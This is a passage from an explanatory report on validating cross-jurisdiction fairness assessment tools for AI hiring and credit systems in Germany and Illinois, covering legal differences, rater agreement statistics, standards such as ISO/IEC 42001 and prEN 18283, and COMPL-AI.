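| Language options in hiring | Useful only as internal evidence, to find unnecessary requirements | Useful only as internal evidence, for the same purpose |
| AI education for the wider community | Does not apply to a product assessment | Does not apply to a product assessment |
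| Participation of affected people | Useful only as internal evidence for applicants; applies with changed settings where a works council has rights | Useful only as internal evidence |
| Range of expertise on the team | Useful only as internal evidence | Useful only as internal evidence |
| Hiring preferences by race or sex to diversify the team | Unlawful to apply as written, unless they meet the conditions for positive action | Unlawful to apply as written |
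| Diverse values in a language model's outputs | Useful only as internal evidence | Useful only as internal evidence for private customers; rewrite for federal contracts to cover accuracy and disclosure |
| Keeping up with changes in the law | Applies with changed settings, as part of the quality management that the AI Act requires from December 2027 | Useful only as internal evidence |

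## Validating a standard across sectors and jurisdictions

Validation means gathering evidence that a tool measures what its makers intend in each setting where people use it. A tool that works well in Munich may do so partly because of German law and German applicants. A vendor can use legal research to adapt each item of a European tool, but that research won't establish whether two assessors would get the same result or whether a bad result points to a real problem.

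### How local law and local data affect a result

A fairness tool's list of protected groups can reflect the law of one jurisdiction. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard fairness measures to fill gaps in the Act, but it takes its protected attributes from the American EEOC, including "age (40 or older)". An assessor who used that list in Germany could miss a hiring tool that marks down applicants in their twenties, whom EU law also protects from age discrimination.

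The influence of local data is harder to spot. Suppose a screener ignores sex and selects 40% of applicants with unbroken careers and 10% of everyone else. The table uses invented figures for the applicants in each place.

| | Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Men with unbroken careers | 80% | 80% |
| Women with unbroken careers | 70% | 40% |
| Men selected | 34% | 34% |
| Women selected | 31% | 22% |
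| Impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.65 |

A difference like this could arise if more women in Germany took long parental leave, which German law allows for up to three years per child. The model is identical in both places and both ratios are correct. But the 0.91 depends on who applied in Illinois as well as on the screener, so the vendor could not quote it to a customer in Munich.

### Evidence that fairness changes with place

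Real data show the same effect. For years, researchers tested fairness methods on a dataset called Adult, which contains fewer than 50,000 records from a 1994 US census survey. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built larger replacements from newer census data covering every state, including one for predicting income with about 1.7 million records. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in others, the gaps between groups varied in ways that the result in the training state did not predict, and a correction that equalised the groups' rates in that state could fail in another.

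The census survey uses the same questions in every state, so differences in record-keeping probably don't explain much of this. Moving from Illinois to Germany also changes the language, school system and CV layout. Predicting income is a different task from ranking applicants, but hiring models are unlikely to transfer better.

*Diagnosing Failures of Fairness Transfer Across Distribution Shift in Real-World Medical Settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar problem in medical models that used skin images and hospital records. A model's fairness in its original setting did not reliably carry over to a new one. Several things could change at once, such as the mix of patients and how common each condition was, whereas many mathematical guarantees of fairness assume that only one thing changes.

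Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024) that models corrected to be fair on their original data often lost that advantage on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic groups tended to stay fairer. A vendor could use that finding to choose between models, but would still have to test the chosen one on local applicants.

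### Designing a validation study

A study needs to cover at least the same two sectors in each of two jurisdictions. If a vendor compared only hiring in Germany with mortgages in Illinois, it could not tell whether a difference came from the jurisdiction or the sector. Studying hiring and mortgages in both places gives four settings, which lets the vendor separate the two effects.

In each setting, two local lawyers should independently assign every item one of the five transfer outcomes and note the legal source and its date. The study should measure agreement only between lawyers in the same setting, because a German employment lawyer and an Illinois one ought to disagree about an item wherever the laws differ. Finding those differences is one purpose of the study.

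People affected by the system should answer two other questions: whether this item would have caught a problem they have met, and whether a vendor could answer it satisfactorily while the problem remained. A blind applicant might point out that an item on accessible forms leaves out the timed test that follows the form. The simulated personas that Shams and colleagues used for their question bank are a poor substitute because they have no experience of applying for a job.

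The vendor's staff then have to try the tool on working systems, with two teams of assessors using the same evidence. They should also plant faults, for example by giving the teams a copy of the screener that secretly uses a separate cut-off for women and seeing who finds it.

### Measuring agreement between two lawyers

Suppose the two lawyers for hiring in Illinois judge 100 items, and the vendor groups their answers into "applies" and "does not apply".

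| | Lawyer B: applies | Lawyer B: does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: applies | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Lawyer A: does not apply | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 75 items, so their raw agreement is 75%. Some of that would happen by chance, because both say "applies" more often than not. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

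kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the lawyers had kept their totals but spread their answers at random, both would have said "applies" for 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of items and "does not apply" for 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%. Chance agreement is therefore 53%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. The lawyers achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

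The common label "moderate" for a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is only a convention. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.65. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the lawyers had agreed that 73 items apply and two do not, and had split 15 and 10 on the other 25 as before, raw agreement would still be 75% but kappa would be about zero. A fixed pass mark for kappa would therefore be as misleading as a fixed impact ratio.

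The 25 splits are more useful than the statistic. If many of them come from different readings of one word, such as "fair", the vendor can rewrite those items and repeat the exercise. It should calculate kappa before the lawyers discuss their answers. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), two researchers screened papers independently and settled any disagreement by discussion. That is a good way to reach a final list, but agreement after a discussion is not evidence that the wording was clear.

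Kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, although a split between "applies unchanged" and "unlawful to apply as written" matters far more than one between "useful only as internal evidence" and "does not apply". A third lawyer should therefore review any item that either lawyer considers unlawful. Two lawyers can also agree on every item and still be wrong. If both had missed the CFPB's rule of July 2026, they would agree that Regulation B still contains an effects test.

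### Comparing findings with audits and rulings

The obvious check is to test whether the tool flags systems that a court or an independent auditor has found unlawful and does not flag those they have cleared. Few systems have such findings, because many cases settle or end on procedural points. Even if the tool flagged all ten unlawful systems in a study, it could still miss as many as 26% of unlawful systems in general, at the usual 95% confidence level.

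Auditors also disagree with each other, as the two reviews of the same 32 companies in New York City showed. If a tool flagged the same 17 companies as the State Comptroller's auditors, including the one that the city's own department had found, it would have no false alarms by the auditors' count and 16 by the department's. The vendor therefore has to examine the quality of each audit before treating its findings as correct.

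A ruling is also evidence only about the law the court applied. If the tool's results match Title VII judgments, that gives the vendor some confidence in the Illinois version but little in the German one.

### What ISO/IEC standards can carry

International standards have the same text in the EU and the US. The best known for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. This focus on organisational processes makes the standard easy to use across jurisdictions, but it also means that a certificate is no evidence of how many women a screener selects.

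McCormack and Bendechache describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a potential aid to conformity with the AI Act, but the standard will not provide a legal presumption of conformity. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it is not meant to be harmonised under the Act. A separate European standard, EN 18286, has that role for quality management. In Germany and Illinois, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is useful only as internal evidence.

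Two other international documents address bias directly. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes ways to measure bias throughout a system's life, and Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) records the document's adoption in Europe in December 2023. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers the treatment of unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict a number. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that the European version of TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a full standard, and that it avoids the questions of what bias is and how to correct it properly.

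International agreement was probably possible because these documents don't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Committees from countries with different discrimination laws can agree on how to calculate a false positive rate, but they would struggle to agree on those choices. The vendor can safely take its vocabulary and formulas from these documents, but should take its groups and thresholds from local law.

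A proposed specification on bias in health care AI (ISO/IEC 26312) is more specialised and may be a better model. In early 2026, an ISO/IEC committee was voting on whether to begin work on it. The specification would help health organisations look for bias when they buy, introduce and monitor a system. This fits the US health rule well, because that rule also places the duty on the hospital. The proposal notes that some jurisdictions call the relevant groups "protected classes", which suggests that its drafters expect the list to vary.

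### The European standard on bias

The harmonised standard that matters most to the vendor, prEN 18283, is still a draft. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is developing it under the title *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. Early in 2026, the committee aimed to send the text to the European Commission by 15 June. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers datasets and includes ways to measure how representative they are.

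A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it, so publishing the standard is not enough. Before the citation, the European Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the Act's requirements. A provider that relies on EN 18286 should check whether the Official Journal has cited it.

EN 18286 also shows how uncertain the timetable is. ETUC reports that when national members voted on the draft in January 2026, too few countries supported it, those countries represented too small a share of the population, and the draft attracted 1,288 comments. The European Parliament gives October 2026 as the standard's publication date, although Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, already listed it as published in July.

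To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier public consultation goes well, and to address the comments in the next version. The first edition of a bias standard could therefore contain faults that someone has already reported, so a tool that cites the standard should specify which edition it uses.

The draft covers bias from algorithm design as well as from data, so it could close one of the gaps that Meding found in the Act, which says little about design choices such as how much weight to give uninterrupted employment. But DIN's summary describes the bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", and indirect discrimination does not depend on what anyone wanted. If an employer specified that the screener should reward unbroken careers, the standard, read narrowly, might not cover the resulting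 gap between women and men, even though a court could still find that gap unlawful. The summary also says that the context is the AI Act, and this may rule out the narrow reading. The vendor should check this point first when the final text appears.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including ones with ISO/IEC 42001 and with AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. An early one covered the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, so users should check which version of a text a crosswalk refers to.

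Crosswalks help to find topics that a tool has missed, but they are much less reliable as proof that two criteria are equivalent, because they usually match headings. NIST's "fair, with harmful bias managed" is an obvious match for the EU principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", but matching them doesn't settle which groups to compare, what data to use or what to do about a gap. McCormack and Bendechache's review of 63 publications found that researchers use "diversity", "non-discrimination" and "fairness" interchangeably, and that fairness has the best-developed numerical measures. A crosswalk built on that literature could pair a question about screen readers with an impact ratio. The vendor would do better to match the five parts of each criterion separately.

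The same criterion can produce different results if assessors follow different procedures. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, 20 of the women withdraw early, and the screener selects 20 women and 25 men. An assessor who counts all applicants gets an impact ratio of 0.80, while one who excludes those who withdrew gets 1.00.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification, and identifies the lack of standard assessment procedures as a major gap. An exception it cites is a 2023 Indian telecommunications standard that sets out a procedure for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Crosswalks mostly connect laws and standards, so a vendor still has to write down details such as how to count withdrawn applications.

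### Data bias profiles and a public dashboard

Some researchers want to standardise the measurements themselves. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) propose a "data bias profile", a set of figures that would accompany a dataset and indicate likely discrimination. To find out which faults matter, they introduced faults into the training data from seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data.

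They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They also changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, as if recruiters had rejected suitable candidates. Finally, they varied the strength of proxies, meaning how easily a person's group could be predicted from the other features. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with strong proxies did much more.

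This result is useful for a European tool, which typically has several items on representative data and few on labels. The vendor should ask who decided that a past applicant was "suitable" before counting how many women are in the dataset. The result is weaker evidence about moving a model between countries, because the training and test data came from the same source each time and five of the seven datasets are American. Leaving a group out may do little harm if its members' records mean the same as everyone else's, but a model trained without any records of German apprenticeships may process them incorrectly. The "unbiased" test data also kept any bias that was in the datasets before the experiment. Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a proof of concept, and it should be used only as internal evidence for now.

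Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard on which companies would report fairness measures from yearly self-audits and display a certificate. Independent experts would need to check the formulas first. The proposal defines "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Those two rates always add up to 100%, so the second requirement adds nothing. The usual definition uses false positive rates rather than false negative rates. Under the published version, a screener that wrongly put forward unqualified men far more often than unqualified women could pass.

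The proposal also says that seven protected attributes would require 5,040 scores. That figure counts every order in which the attributes can be listed, but "Black women" and "women who are Black" are the same group. Seven attributes can be combined in 127 ways, although each combination covers several groups. Neither mistake defeats the case for public reporting, but if the proposal had become a standard, every company that used it would have repeated both.

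### COMPL-AI and the AI Act as a set of tests

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to turn the Act into tests. The researchers derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals and from its articles, then assigned existing benchmarks to each requirement where they could. They tested 12 language models from 2023 and 2024, which scored between 0.58 and 0.68 out of 1 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Those models are long out of date, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

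The tests' main strength is that a user can trace each one to a provision of the EU AI Act. One fairness test checks whether a model's guess about a person's income depends on that person's sex. Another compares the recommendations a model gives to people with different protected characteristics.

The connection to European law weakens when the recital is turned into benchmarks. The recital refers to discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "prohibited by Union or national law". Guldimann and colleagues keep the aim of avoiding both, but don't ask what either law prohibits. One of their benchmarks, BBQ, uses stereotypes that its creators chose for their relevance to English speakers in the United States, so a good score would be weak evidence about prejudice in an EU city such as Munich.

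The averages can also hide a test that does not work. Every model got a perfect score for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. The researchers report this and state that their results have no legal force. COMPL-AI tests language models in isolation, so it is not directly useful for assessing a conventional ranking model. If the vendor's product used a language model to summarise CVs, the tests could help as internal evidence in the EU or the US.

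### Three designs for a shared tool

A single universal list takes the least work to design and makes results look comparable. But it faces a problem that Davis and Schmidt see in European standards, which may be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values. "Treat groups fairly" is valid everywhere but doesn't decide any particular case, while "report results by race for every applicant" breaks the law in some places.

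Separate local lists avoid this problem, since local lawyers can write each one from scratch. But a vendor with customers in 20 jurisdictions would have 20 lists, and improving one would not improve the others. If two results differed, the vendor also could not tell whether the systems or the questions caused the difference.

A common core with dated local annexes is the best compromise. The core contains what can stay the same, such as how to calculate a selection rate, count withdrawn applications and record the cause of a gap. Each annex contains the local settings. An item should enter the core only if the lawyers in every sector and jurisdiction consider it lawful there. The table shows possible annexes for one core item, "compare the share of each group that gets an interview, and investigate any gap that reaches the set level".

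| Annex entry | Hiring in Germany | Hiring in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Grounds in EU and German equality law, with age groups both above and below 40 | Grounds in Title VII and Illinois law, with age from 40 |
| Level that triggers an inquiry | One that the provider sets in advance and can justify | Impact ratio below 0.8, or a statistically significant gap |
| Data | Ordinary records for sex and age; Article 4a or another exception for ethnic origin | Voluntary form that recruiters cannot see |
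| Permitted response | Correct the cause; take legal advice before any positive action | Correct the cause for everyone; never adjust scores by group |
| Status in December 2026 | Equality law applies; the AI Act's bias duties start on 2 December 2027; prEN 18283 is a draft | House Bill 3773 applies; check whether the EEOC has rescinded the Uniform Guidelines |
| Review early if | The Official Journal cites a bias standard | The EEOC completes the rescission, or a court interprets House Bill 3773 |

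Under this design, two companies could both advertise that they meet the core while using annexes with very different demands. Anyone who publishes a result should therefore name the annex and its date.

### Objections to a validated standard

The most serious objection is that standards bodies should not decide questions about rights. Davis and Schmidt describe critics' view that the committees must either decide what counts as bias themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or look for a consensus that may not exist. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominate AI standards work and that the public cannot see who the experts represent. In August 2025, after the complaint, the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

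The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. It found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but it suggested more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). As a further safeguard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Official Journal has cited it. The Court of Justice can also interpret harmonised standards, having held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that they form part of EU law.

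These safeguards answer only part of the objection. The Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, and a technical detail can decide who passes. In the earlier example, counting withdrawn applicants changed the impact ratio from 1.00 to 0.80. A better reply is to limit the standard to the procedure for measuring a gap and leave the courts to decide whether the gap is justified. Wachter and colleagues argue that nobody should automate that decision. Even without that limit, a presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not decide a rejected applicant's discrimination claim.

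Cost is a more practical problem. If a lawyer needs ten minutes for each of the question bank's 253 items, two lawyers in each of four settings would need about 337 hours. A core of 40 items would take them about 53 hours. Vendors could also share the cost of annexes, since Illinois hiring law, for example, is the same for all of them. A small company that cannot afford the core review or a share of the annexes should begin with the items that require collecting sensitive data or changing a result, because those steps are the most likely to be illegal somewhere.

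The law may also change before a study is finished. A team that had started validating a tool against Colorado's 2024 Act in January 2026 would have lost the standard it was testing against by mid-May. Dated annexes limit the damage because the core formulas do not depend on a statute, and the lawyers need to reassess only the entries that have changed. There will still be a delay between a change in the law and a new annex, so the vendor should give every annex an expiry date, perhaps a year after its last review, and set up the software to withhold results after that date.
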